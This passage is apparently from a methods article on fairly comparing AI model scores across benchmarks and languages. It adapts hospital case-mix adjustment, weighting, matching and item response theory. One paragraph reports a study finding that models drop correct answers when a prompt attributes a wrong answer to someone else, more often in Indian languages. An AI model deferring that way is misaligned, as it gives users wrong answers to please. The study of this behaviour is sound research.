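Health statisticians use this method to compare hospitals. They divide a hospital's observed deaths by the number expected from its patients' characteristics and multiply by 100 to get the standardized mortality ratio. The adjustment can change which hospitals look bad. In *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*, nine Dutch hospitals had unusually high death rates within 30 days of a hip fracture before adjustment. After adjustment, eight did, and five of those were not among the original nine.

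These ratios become misleading when used to rank several groups. Suppose the developer adds a domain C, where the model has the same success rates as in B (88%, 60% and 30%) but the tasks have A's easier mix. C's observed score is 72.3% and its expected score is 77.5%, so its ratio is 93%, compared with 86% for B. The model seems to do better in C than in B, although it does equally well in both at every difficulty level. The ratios differ because each uses its own domain's mix as weights, and B's mix puts more weight on the strata where the model falls furthest short of its results in A.

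Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, describe two hospitals that have the same death rate as each other among high-risk patients, and also among low-risk patients. Yet the hospital with 40% high-risk patients has a mortality ratio of 105, and the one with 30% has a ratio of 112. HSCIC, England's health statistics agency, tells readers of its *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015) to compare each hospital trust with the national baseline and not to rank trusts against each other.

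The error is small when the mixes are similar. Nicholl and colleagues compared a ratio of this kind with a directly standardized one for 146 English hospitals and found very little difference. But AI benchmarks often differ in difficulty far more than general hospitals differ in their patients, so this result gives only weak support for ranking models by such ratios.

### Empty strata

Direct standardization has its own weakness, which is that every group needs cases in every stratum. Nicholl and colleagues show how an empty one can reverse a comparison. Two hospitals have these death rates per 100 admissions, and the standard mix is the national one:

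| | Children | Adults | Elderly | Standardized rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of national admissions | 25% | 50% | 25% | |
| First hospital | 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Second hospital | none admitted | 12 | 24 | 12 |

The second hospital's death rate is 20% higher for both kinds of patient that it treats, yet its standardized rate is 20% lower. This is because the hospital treats no children, and the formula in effect sets their death rate to zero. The error is visible in the output because the weights used add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

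Dividing by 0.75 raises the second hospital's rate to 16, which is 7% worse than the first. This still understates the gap, because the first hospital's figure includes children, who have a high death rate. If the analyst leaves children out for both, the rates are 13.3 and 16, and the full 20% difference returns. The comparison then covers only adults and the elderly, so it can't show how well the second hospital would treat children.

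Success rates are biased in the opposite direction. If a benchmark has no hard tasks and the software skips the empty stratum, the model's standardized score is too low, as though it had failed every hard task. Rescaling the weights then makes the score too high.

Adding features creates more empty strata. Three difficulty levels, five programming languages and four kinds of task make 60 strata, and a benchmark of 200 tasks will leave many of them empty or nearly empty. The hospital data had more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. It covered about 6 million admissions, yet all 146 hospitals had empty strata, and the weights used often added up to less than 0.8.

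Nicholl and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping patients by risk. They fit one statistical model to all the hospitals' data to predict each patient's chance of dying from the recorded characteristics. They then sort patients into bands of similar risk, with about the same number of deaths in each, and standardize directly over the bands. Ten bands were enough, since the hospital ranking they produced correlated at 0.998 with the ranking from 25 bands. Two of the eight hospitals that looked worst under ordinary direct standardization were not among the worst 40 under this method.

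For AI tasks, the equivalent is to predict each task's chance of success from features such as its difficulty label, language and length, then compare domains within bands of predicted success. If a kind of task appears only in domain B, its prediction is based entirely on results in B, which can hide a weakness there. As with difficulty labels, the predictions should therefore come from other models' results.

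### Matching

Matching avoids strata by pairing individual tasks. For each task in domain B, the analyst finds a task in A of the same or nearly the same difficulty, discards any task without a close enough partner, and averages the difference over the *m* pairs:

matched gap = (1 ÷ *m*) × sum over pairs of (result on A's task − result on B's task)

Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With 100 tasks in each domain and no task used twice, the example gives 20 easy pairs, 25 medium and 15 hard. The average gap over these 60 pairs is (20 × 2 + 25 × 10 + 15 × 10) ÷ 60 = 7.3 points.

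That figure applies to a mix of 33% easy, 42% medium and 25% hard tasks, which neither domain has. The mix resulted from the matching, because A had too few hard tasks to pair with B's and B had too few easy tasks to pair with A's. An analyst who wants the gap on B's mix can reuse A's tasks until every task in B has a partner. This gives a gap of 8.4 points on average, but it uses each hard task in A three times, which triples the weight of any chance error in that task's result.

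Matching is easy to explain, and readers can inspect the pairs, but here it discards 40 of the 100 tasks in each domain.

### Weighting

Weighting keeps the tasks and changes how much each one counts. To give A's tasks B's mix, the analyst weights every task by the ratio of the two shares:

weight = (share of B's tasks at this difficulty) ÷ (share of A's tasks at this difficulty)

An easy task in A gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.60 = 0.33, a medium one gets 1.4 and a hard one gets 3. A's weighted score is then 60.5%, the same as with direct standardization, because the two methods are the same calculation when the weights come from strata. Weighting is more useful when difficulty is continuous or there are many features, because the analyst can estimate the weights without forming strata.

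Inverse-probability weighting bases the estimate on *e*, the probability that a task with given features belongs to domain B when the two sets are pooled. A classifier trained to predict each task's domain can estimate *e*. Each task in A gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 − *e*) and each task in B a weight of 1 ÷ *e*, so tasks that are unusual for their own domain count more. Each domain's adjusted score is the sum of weight × result divided by the sum of weights. If the sets are the same size, this reproduces the average mix and the gap of 6.8 points.

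| Weight for a task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In A, to reach B's mix | 0.33 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| In A, inverse probability | 1.33 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| In B, inverse probability | 4.00 | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| In A, shared overlap | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| In B, shared overlap | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

### Comparing only where the tasks overlap

The last two rows of the table use a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They wanted to explain why a model does worse on new data than on the kind of data it learned from, and they started from the point that performance is comparable only on cases that occur in both. They therefore define a shared population concentrated on the *overlap*, the range of cases that both sets contain. At each value of the features, its density is proportional to

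(A's density × B's density) ÷ (A's density + B's density)

which is large only where both densities are. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to guess which set a task came from, and record its probability *e* for set B.
2. With sets of equal size, weight each task in A by *e* and each task in B by 1 − *e*. (For unequal sets, divide both weights by (1 − *α*)*e* + *α*(1 − *e*), where *α* is B's share of all the tasks.)
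3. Calculate both weighted scores.
4. Subtract along the chain from A's raw score to A's weighted score, B's weighted score and B's raw score.

A task that the classifier assigns to its own set with high probability gets almost no weight. With equal sets, no weight can exceed 1, so a rare task can't dominate the result as it can under inverse-probability weighting.

In the example, the score falls from 77.5% to 69.1%, then to 62.0%, and finally to 52.1%. The first drop, 8.4 points, comes from removing the easy tasks that are common in A and rare in B. The second, 7.1 points, is the gap on shared tasks. The third, 9.9 points, comes from adding the hard tasks that are common in B and rare in A. The first and third drops total 18.3 points, close to the 18.6 from the Kitagawa decomposition, though Cai and colleagues caution that the division between these two drops is somewhat arbitrary.

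They tested the method on census data where the cause of each drop was known. In one test, a model trained to predict employment, mainly on people aged 25 or under, did worse on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop to the change in population. When the training data had no older people at all, the last part of the drop was the largest, a sign that the cases were unfamiliar to the model. When older people were present but scarce, the first part grew, and reweighting the existing training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

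Cai and colleagues trained a model on data about people in West Virginia that left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed a substantial share of the drop to the middle part, which covers different outcomes among people who looked alike in the data. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. The 7.1 points in the comparison of domains could likewise reflect a task property that the labels leave out.

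Pfohl and colleagues' reweighting builds on this method but requires more overlap, because it weights the whole population to match one group's mix.

### Chest X-rays with the same prior risk

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) shows how much the results of matching and weighting can differ on real data. The researchers used MIMIC-CXR, one of the collections from the underdiagnosis dispute. They trained an image model to detect 13 findings and tested it on 20,770 X-rays from patients who had been in the hospital before.

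Doctors reading an X-ray usually know something about the patient. To approximate this knowledge, Wang and colleagues trained text classifiers to predict each finding using only the discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays. The predictions were informative for some findings, such as fluid in the lungs (edema, AUROC 0.751), but nearly useless for others, such as a widened central chest (AUROC 0.566). The researchers treated each prediction as the patient's prior risk and compared the image model's AUROC in the lowest-risk quarter of X-rays, the middle half and the highest-risk quarter.

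The model did worse in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest for 12 of the 13 findings, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. It was therefore least reliable for patients whose doctors already had reason to suspect the disease.

The researchers then removed the link between prior risk and the finding in two ways. For the weighted result, each X-ray counted in proportion to

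weight = P(finding present or absent, as observed) ÷ P(the same, given the prior risk)

Pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung, appears in 3.5% of the X-rays. A patient with a pneumothorax gets a weight of 3.5 ÷ 0.5 = 7 if their prior risk was 0.5%, and 3.5 ÷ 20 = 0.175 if it was 20%. Surprising cases therefore get more weight, so that prior risk no longer predicts the finding in the weighted data. For the matched result, the researchers paired each positive X-ray with a negative one of nearly identical prior risk, using an algorithm that minimizes the total difference in prior risk across all pairs.

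| Finding (AUROC) | Lowest-risk quarter | Middle half | Highest-risk quarter | All X-rays | Weighted | Matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.728 | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
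| Partly collapsed lung | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.738 | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.695 |
| Widened central chest | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.658 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.589 |

Weighting lowered the AUROC for every finding, though significantly for only six. Matching lowered it significantly for all 13, and usually by much more.

Weighting and matching give different AUROCs because they describe different patients. Weighting keeps the overall base rate and gives positive and negative cases the same spread of prior risk as the full group. Most of the negatives are still patients whom nobody would have suspected of being sick. The weighted AUROC estimates how well the model would do among all these patients if their history carried no information. Matching keeps nearly all the positives and selects negatives that resemble them, so patients in the matched set tend to have a high prior risk. The matched AUROC estimates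 how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones who had looked equally likely to be sick.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the drops, but the data can't distinguish between them. The model may partly infer a patient's history from the image, an inference that a doctor who knows the history doesn't need. Alternatively, negative cases with a high prior risk may be harder to read, for instance because of lasting signs of earlier illness.

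Neither explanation seems to account for the whole matched result. For all 13 findings, the matched AUROC is lower than the AUROC in the highest-risk quarter, and for pneumothorax it is 0.12 lower. Matching also lowered the AUROC for a widened central chest from 0.707 to 0.589, although the notes predicted that finding so poorly that matching on them should hardly have mattered. One possible cause is that X-rays from the same hospital stay share earlier notes, so their prior risks are identical and they match perfectly. If many pairs were like this, the model had to tell apart two X-rays of one patient taken days apart. Matching AI tasks could produce the same effect if the closest matches came from the same codebase or document, so it's worth counting how many pairs share a source.

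The matched set also has a base rate of 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but the accuracy of predicted probabilities does. Errors in these probabilities were much larger after matching, and at least part of that increase comes from the changed base rate.

### One threshold for everyone

The ranking of low-risk and high-risk patients reversed when Wang and colleagues switched from separate thresholds to a single one. They first set a threshold within each risk group so that 95% of the negative X-rays in that group stayed unflagged. Then they set one threshold that did this for all the X-rays together. For fluid in the lungs:

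| Prior risk | Sensitivity, own threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Specificity, shared threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | 59.5% | 24.6% | 99.1% |
| Middle half | 44.7% | 39.1% | 96.1% |
| Highest quarter | 29.9% | 52.1% | 87.1% |

With separate thresholds, the model detects twice as many cases in the lowest-risk quarter as in the highest. With a shared threshold, it detects fewer than half as many in the lowest-risk quarter as in the highest. The model gives higher scores to high-risk patients whether or not they have the condition, so a shared threshold flags more of them in both groups. Judged only by sensitivity under the shared threshold, the model would look best for the highest-risk patients, even though it is worst at distinguishing which of them have the condition.

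At the shared threshold, the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of disease, is about 27 in the lowest-risk quarter (24.6 ÷ 0.9) and about 4 in the highest (52.1 ÷ 12.9). Murad and colleagues found the same pattern of higher sensitivity and lower specificity in medical studies with high base rates. A hospital that will use one threshold still needs the shared-threshold figures.

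### Extreme weights

Thin overlap can make a weighted comparison badly wrong even when no stratum is empty. Suppose domain A has 1,000 tasks, of which 600 are easy, 398 medium and only 2 hard, and the analyst reweights them to B's mix. Each hard task then gets a weight of 225, and the two together make up 45% of the score. The correct score is 60.5%. With the model's usual success rates on the easy and medium tasks, the adjusted score is 42.5% if it fails both hard tasks, 65% if it solves one and 87.5% if it solves both.

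The score alone gives no warning, but the *effective sample size* does:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In this case, it is about 10, so the 1,000 tasks give roughly as precise an estimate as 10 equally weighted ones would. In the original example, reweighting A's 100 tasks to B's mix leaves an effective sample of 52, which is a tolerable loss. Two other useful checks are the largest weight and how far the adjusted score moves when the analyst drops the most heavily weighted task.

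A common remedy is to cap the weights. Wang and colleagues did something similar by keeping every prior risk between 0.1% and 99.9% before calculating weights. Capping makes the score steadier but changes the task mix it represents. If the analyst caps the weights in this example at 20, hard tasks make up 7% of the weighted set instead of the intended 45%, and the adjusted score is about 75%. Readers can see this gap if the report shows the weighted mix next to the target mix.

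With so few hard tasks, it is usually better to drop the hard stratum from the comparison and say so, or to run the model on more hard tasks in domain A. A regression will still produce an adjusted gap for the hard tasks by extending the trend from the easier ones. The gap's margin of error can look acceptably small because the regression assumes that the trend continues.

### Difficulty that nobody measured

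No adjustment can remove a difference between tasks that the analyst didn't record. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* calls the resulting mistake the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", in which people attribute any gap that remains after adjustment to the quality of care. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four ways of adjusting for differences between patients in non-randomised studies, and none removed the bias adequately.

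Unlike extreme weights, unmeasured difficulty doesn't show up in the usual output. The strata can be full, the weights moderate and the margin of error small even when the domains differ in a way nobody measured. An analyst can still calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the gap. Suppose that some tasks contain misleading instructions, which lower the model's success rate by 40 points at every difficulty level. These tasks would explain the whole 6.8-point gap if they were 17 percentage points more common in domain B than in A, since 0.17 × 40 = 6.8. Reading 50 tasks from each domain would probably reveal a difference that large.

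The analyst can also check the adjustment by adding a second measure of difficulty. If the gap falls from 6.8 points to 3 when the analyst adjusts for human completion time as well as the labels, the labels didn't capture all of the difference in difficulty, and a third measure might lower the gap further. A stable gap is more reassuring, though both measures could leave out the same part of the difference.

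Finding features on which the two sets look alike isn't enough, because those features may relate differently to the right answer in each set. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image model trained to represent old and new images in ways that were hard to tell apart. Compared with an ordinary model, less of its drop in accuracy came from a changed mix of features, as intended, but much more came from a changed relationship between the features and the right answer. It was no more accurate on new images than the ordinary model. A difficulty scale on which two benchmarks have identical averages can hide a real difference in the same way.

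### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment can also create a gap where none existed. It assumes that a label means the same thing in both groups. Nicholl called relying on this assumption when it is false the *constant risk fallacy*. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with two imaginary hospitals with the same patients, the same care and 1,500 deaths each. One records its patients' other illnesses correctly. The other leaves many out, so its patients look healthier than they are, and its expected number of deaths falls to 743. The crude comparison was fair, but after adjustment the first hospital's mortality ratio is 100 and the second's is 202.

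Difficulty labels can fail in the same way. Suppose that two benchmarks are identical, each with 50 easy tasks that a model solves 90% of the time and 50 hard ones that it solves 40% of the time. It scores 65% on both. The first benchmark's annotators label every task correctly, but the second's are more cautious and label half of the easy tasks "hard":

| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
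| Labeled easy | 50 tasks, 90% solved | 25 tasks, 90% solved |
| Labeled hard | 50 tasks, 40% solved | 75 tasks, 56.7% solved |
| Raw score | 65% | 65% |
| Standardized to half easy, half hard | 65% | 73.3% |

Standardizing produced an 8.3-point gap because the annotators labeled differently. The random labeling errors in the previous section affected both sets equally, so their only effect was to leave part of the original gap in place. Errors that differ between the sets can create a new gap.

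A label's meaning can also vary even when everyone records it correctly. Emergency patients are usually seriously ill, but some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies. The adjustment then overestimates how ill those hospitals' patients are, which lowers their mortality ratios.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in four English hospitals with mortality ratios from 88 to 143. They tested for interactions by checking whether each patient characteristic had the same relationship with death in every hospital as in the national model. They found no interaction for sex or deprivation and only a tiny one for age. Emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than in the national model, depending on the hospital and year. The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio generally had the largest share of emergency patients who left the same day, and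 the hospital with the highest ratio had the smallest.

The score for other illnesses also had an uneven relationship with death at first. As the hospitals began to record more diagnoses per patient, this unevenness shrank, and it was no longer significant by the third year. That is good evidence that record-keeping had caused much of the unevenness.

*Monitoring mortality*, a published reply, accepts that poor coding affects the ratios but argues that the size of the effect is what matters, and that the imaginary hospitals are an extreme case. This objection is fair for the illness score but less convincing for the emergency figures. Each extra point on the illness score changed the odds of death by at most 8% more or less than the national model assumed, which is far too little to double a hospital's ratio.

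For AI tasks, the interaction test means comparing the gap across strata. In the mislabeled benchmarks, the gap is zero for tasks labeled easy and 16.7 points for tasks labeled hard. The gap between the two domains at the start of this section is also uneven, at 2, 10 and 10 points, but there the model may really be worse at demanding work in domain B. No statistical test can distinguish a real weakness from a label that changes its meaning, so Mohammed and colleagues had to investigate how the hospitals admitted patients and recorded illnesses.

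They also give a rule for spotting risky variables in advance, which is to suspect any variable that would have a different value if the same patient were at another hospital. A patient's age wouldn't change, but the list of recorded illnesses might. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one recorded as a stroke and the other as a faint. Its risk model uses blood measurements instead of diagnoses because identical patients will normally have the same measurements.

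For benchmarks, the rule requires that a task would keep its label if it moved to the other set. Labels from two teams of annotators often fail this test, while success rates from one panel of models run under identical conditions on both sets should pass. If only the teams' labels exist, the shuffled re-rating from the previous section will show whether they differ. In the example above, correcting the labels would return the second benchmark's standardized score to 65%.

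## Putting different tests on one difficulty scale

Standardizing, matching and weighting all need tasks of similar difficulty in both sets, so they can't compare a model that took only an easy test with one that took only a hard test. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and questions on a single numerical scale, so results from both tests become estimates of ability. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recounts that psychologists developed item response theory to separate ability from the difficulty of the test.

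### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It gives the chance that a test-taker with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters:

| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
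| Chance of a correct answer | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A question's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. The units are called logits, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. When all the questions on a test are equally hard, the formula turns a score *p* into an ability:

*θ* = *b* + ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

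Suppose one model answers 70% of questions of difficulty 0, and another answers 50% of questions of difficulty 1.2. The first has an ability of 0 + ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85, and the second has an ability of 1.2 + ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 1.2. The second model has the higher ability, although it scored 20 points lower. It should score about 77% on the first model's test.

The two-parameter model adds *discrimination*, *a*, which is how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

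P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

An AI model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 62% chance of solving it if the question's discrimination, *a*, is 0.5, and an 88% chance if *a* is 2. Under the one-parameter model, a test-taker's estimated ability depends only on how many questions they get right, provided everyone answers the same questions. Under the two-parameter model, it also depends on which questions they get right, because those with high discrimination count for more.

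A three-parameter version adds a guessing floor *c*, making the chance of success *c* plus (1 − *c*) times the two-parameter formula. The floor matters when one test is multiple-choice and the other isn't. If a model guesses blindly among four options when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 50% corrects to 33%, which puts the model's ability 0.69 units below the questions' difficulty. The one-parameter formula would put its ability level with their difficulty.

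### How researchers estimate the numbers

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand. Researchers start with a grid of results, with one row per model, one column per question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed grid most probable. In the one-parameter model, the best fit is the one where every model's predicted number of correct answers equals its actual number, and the same holds for every question. Cells can be empty, because the fit takes account of who attempted each question. (A simpler additive version of this joint estimate can adjust the scores of forecasters who answered different questions.)

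If a model answers every question correctly, there is no finite best estimate of its ability, because a higher ability always fits the results better. Researchers usually assume in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely, which keeps the estimate finite.

Estimated abilities also have random error. Under the one-parameter model, the standard error is roughly 1 ÷ √(sum of P(1 − P) over the questions). With 100 questions in each test, the gap of 0.35 between the two models above has a 95% margin of error of about 0.58, so the true gap could easily be zero. With 1,000 questions in each, the margin is about 0.18.

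### Linking two tests with anchor items

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted chance unchanged, so researchers have to choose the zero, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0. If they fit two tests separately, each test gets its own zero, and an ability of 0.85 on one scale can't be compared with an ability of 0 on the other. The worked example assumed that somebody already knew how much harder the second test was.

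Anchor items supply that link. They are questions that appear in both tests, or that the analyst assumes are equally hard in both. Suppose the two tests share four questions:

| Anchor | Difficulty on the first test's scale | Difficulty on the second test's scale | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| Question 2 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Question 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
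| Question 4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The average difference is 1.2, so the analyst adds 1.2 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale. The second model, whose ability was 0 on its own test's scale, moves to 1.2. (Under the two-parameter model, the scales can also have different units, so the link needs a multiplier as well.)

One bad anchor question can reverse the ranking. Suppose question 4 had leaked into the training data of the models used to calibrate the first test, making it look 2 units easier there. Its difference would be −0.8, and the average difference would drop to 0.7. The second model's estimated ability would then be 0.7, below the first model's 0.85. Longer tests wouldn't help, because the error of 0.5 is in the link between the tests, not in either model's results.

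Checking each anchor separately would reveal the problem here, and the median difference, 1.15, would barely change. It also helps to state how wrong the link would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, the second model leads for any link above 0.85.

Two tests can also share test-takers instead of questions. If the same models score 73% on one test and 50% on the other, the second test is about one unit harder. This works only if the models are equally good at what the two tests measure, an assumption that becomes a serious problem when the tests are in different languages.

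### Why equal gaps look unequal in percentages

A fixed difference in ability produces very different percentage gaps depending on how hard the questions are. For two models one unit apart:

| Questions | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard for both | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Matched to the weaker model | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Easy for both | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

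Because scores compress near 100%, a gap between languages can appear to shrink when the test has only become easier for the model. Suppose a model's ability is one unit lower in Swahili than in English, and it scores 50% in Swahili and 73% in English. Its successor is about three units better in both languages and scores 95% and 98%. The developer could report that the language gap had shrunk from 23 points to 3, but Swahili speakers with harder requests would still see a large gap.

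Mixing difficulties within a test also narrows the gaps between models' scores. If half the questions have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, models with abilities of 0 and 1 score 50% and 61%, a gap of 11 points instead of 23. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for benchmark designers. Questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark sensitive within a narrow range of ability, while varied questions cover a wider range but with few at each level, which makes results noisier.

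Converting percentages to abilities magnifies small errors near the extremes. The difference between 98% and 99% is 0.7 units, while the difference between 50% and 51% is 0.04 units. A few errors in the answer key can therefore considerably distort the estimated abilities of the best models.

Another objection is that units of ability may not be real quantities. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that someone whose chance of outscoring another person on a math test rises from 50% to 73% to 88% has not necessarily gained one unit of mathematical ability and then another. The steps are equal only because the formula makes them equal. This seems right, and it limits claims such as "twice as much progress". It matters less for a ranking on a shared test, since any other curve that rises with ability would usually give the same order.

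### Choosing questions to suit each model

Once the difficulties are known, researchers can hold them fixed and estimate a new model's ability from whichever questions it answered. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to give every model a different test. They fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks. Their method then works like an adaptive school exam:

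1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Find the unused question that would tell the most about a model of that ability.
3. Ask it, update the estimate and repeat until the question budget runs out.

The measure in the second step is called Fisher information and equals *a*² × P × (1 − P). For a given discrimination *a*, it is highest when the model's chance of success, P, is 50%. Stronger models therefore get harder questions, and every model's percentage score tends toward 50%. Comparing these percentages would be useless, but the abilities can be compared because they are on one scale.

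Hofmann and colleagues tested this on saved versions of six models from different points in their training. They measured how far each version's estimated rank was from its rank on another benchmark for the same skill, and how much the results fluctuated from one version to the next:

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
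| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability reduced the rank error even when the questions were chosen at random. Adaptive selection mainly made the results less variable, and with 500 questions it hardly changed the rank error. It also avoided faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. Sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled questions when chosen adaptively and 0.75 when chosen at random.

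Compression affected the results of OLMo2-7B, one of the six models, during training. Its percentage score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stopped improving over the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability kept rising. Someone looking only at the percentage would have thought the further training had no effect.

However, the scale can't rank questions that none of the 102 models solved, and adaptive selection quickly gives a stronger new model those questions. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the scale regularly. They also tried a single scale for all six benchmarks, but it worked less well than separate ones.

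### Treating whole benchmarks as questions

Results for individual questions are often unavailable, but total scores are easy to find. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter formula to total scores, treating each benchmark as if it were one question:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*slope* × (*capability* − *difficulty*))

A benchmark's slope corresponds to discrimination, and it is shallower when the tasks vary more in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks to a common scale. If a model scores 50% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both have a slope of 1, the new one is one unit harder. A newer model that was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50% is then one unit more capable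 than the older model. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because limited overlap produced more implausible estimates.

This method underlies the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The current version combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To fix the scale, Epoch AI's *Methodology* places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

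| Capability index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Two models ten index points apart would differ by 20 percentage points on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and by 47 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Someone comparing the raw gaps would think the lead was more than twice as large on the puzzles.

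The scale was fairly stable when Ho and colleagues varied the data. With the full data, the best models improved by 0.55 units per year on the paper's original scale. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median estimate was 0.54, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale changed the estimates only slightly.

They also checked whether developers tune their models to particular benchmarks, a problem much like the leaked anchor. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers publicize than on others, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences just as large.

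Benchmarks that almost every model fails are harder to place on the scale. Their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely affects the score. Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are. Using only total scores also makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its influence on the index without adding any information.

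Index values are meaningful only relative to one another. Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's value can shift when it adds results for other models, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. The two reference models have no margin of error by construction, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Analysts comparing two models should take both values from the same release of the index.

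### Languages with no shared questions

Linking tests across languages is hard because it depends on whether translated questions stay equally difficult. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four models on 1,000 questions in each of five languages. The English questions came from MMLU-Pro, and those in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu came from IndicMMLU-Pro. The models averaged 62% in English and 48% in the Indian languages.

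If all the questions within each set were equally hard, that would be a gap of 0.57 units. But the two sets aren't translations of each other, and they may differ in subjects, answer options and difficulty. The gap could come from weaker ability in the Indian languages, from harder questions, or from both. The same four models took both sets, but using them to link the sets would require assuming that the models are equally able in every language, which is what's in question.

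Ravikiran and Vohra mainly studied how often a model abandons a correct answer after the prompt attributes a wrong one to someone else. Even on questions that all three other models had answered correctly, models did this 6.6% of the time in English and 16.1% in the Indian languages. Grouping questions this way doesn't make them comparable across languages, because the groups depend on the models' command of each language, as in the earlier example of translated questions. Ravikiran and Vohra make no causal claim about language and say that isolating its effect would require matched translations.

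### Assuming that translation leaves difficulty unchanged

Matched translations allow a much simpler analysis. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages, using a one-parameter model. Each question has one difficulty in all languages, while each model has a separate ability in each language. For any one question, the difference between a model's log-odds of success in Greek and in English is then

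(ability in Greek − *b*) − (ability in English − *b*) = ability in Greek − ability in English

The difference between a model's ability in two languages doesn't depend on the difficulty of the questions or on where the scale's zero is set. On questions that need no local knowledge, the models' ability was on average 0.79 units lower in the local language than in English. The gap was smallest for French (0.37) and Chinese (0.44), and no model in the main comparison did better in a local language than in English.

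Results on questions about local culture were mixed. To separate knowledge from command of the language, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the gap between languages on general questions from the gap on cultural ones. The difference favored the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. They concluded that models access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but their weaker command of that language often hides this advantage.

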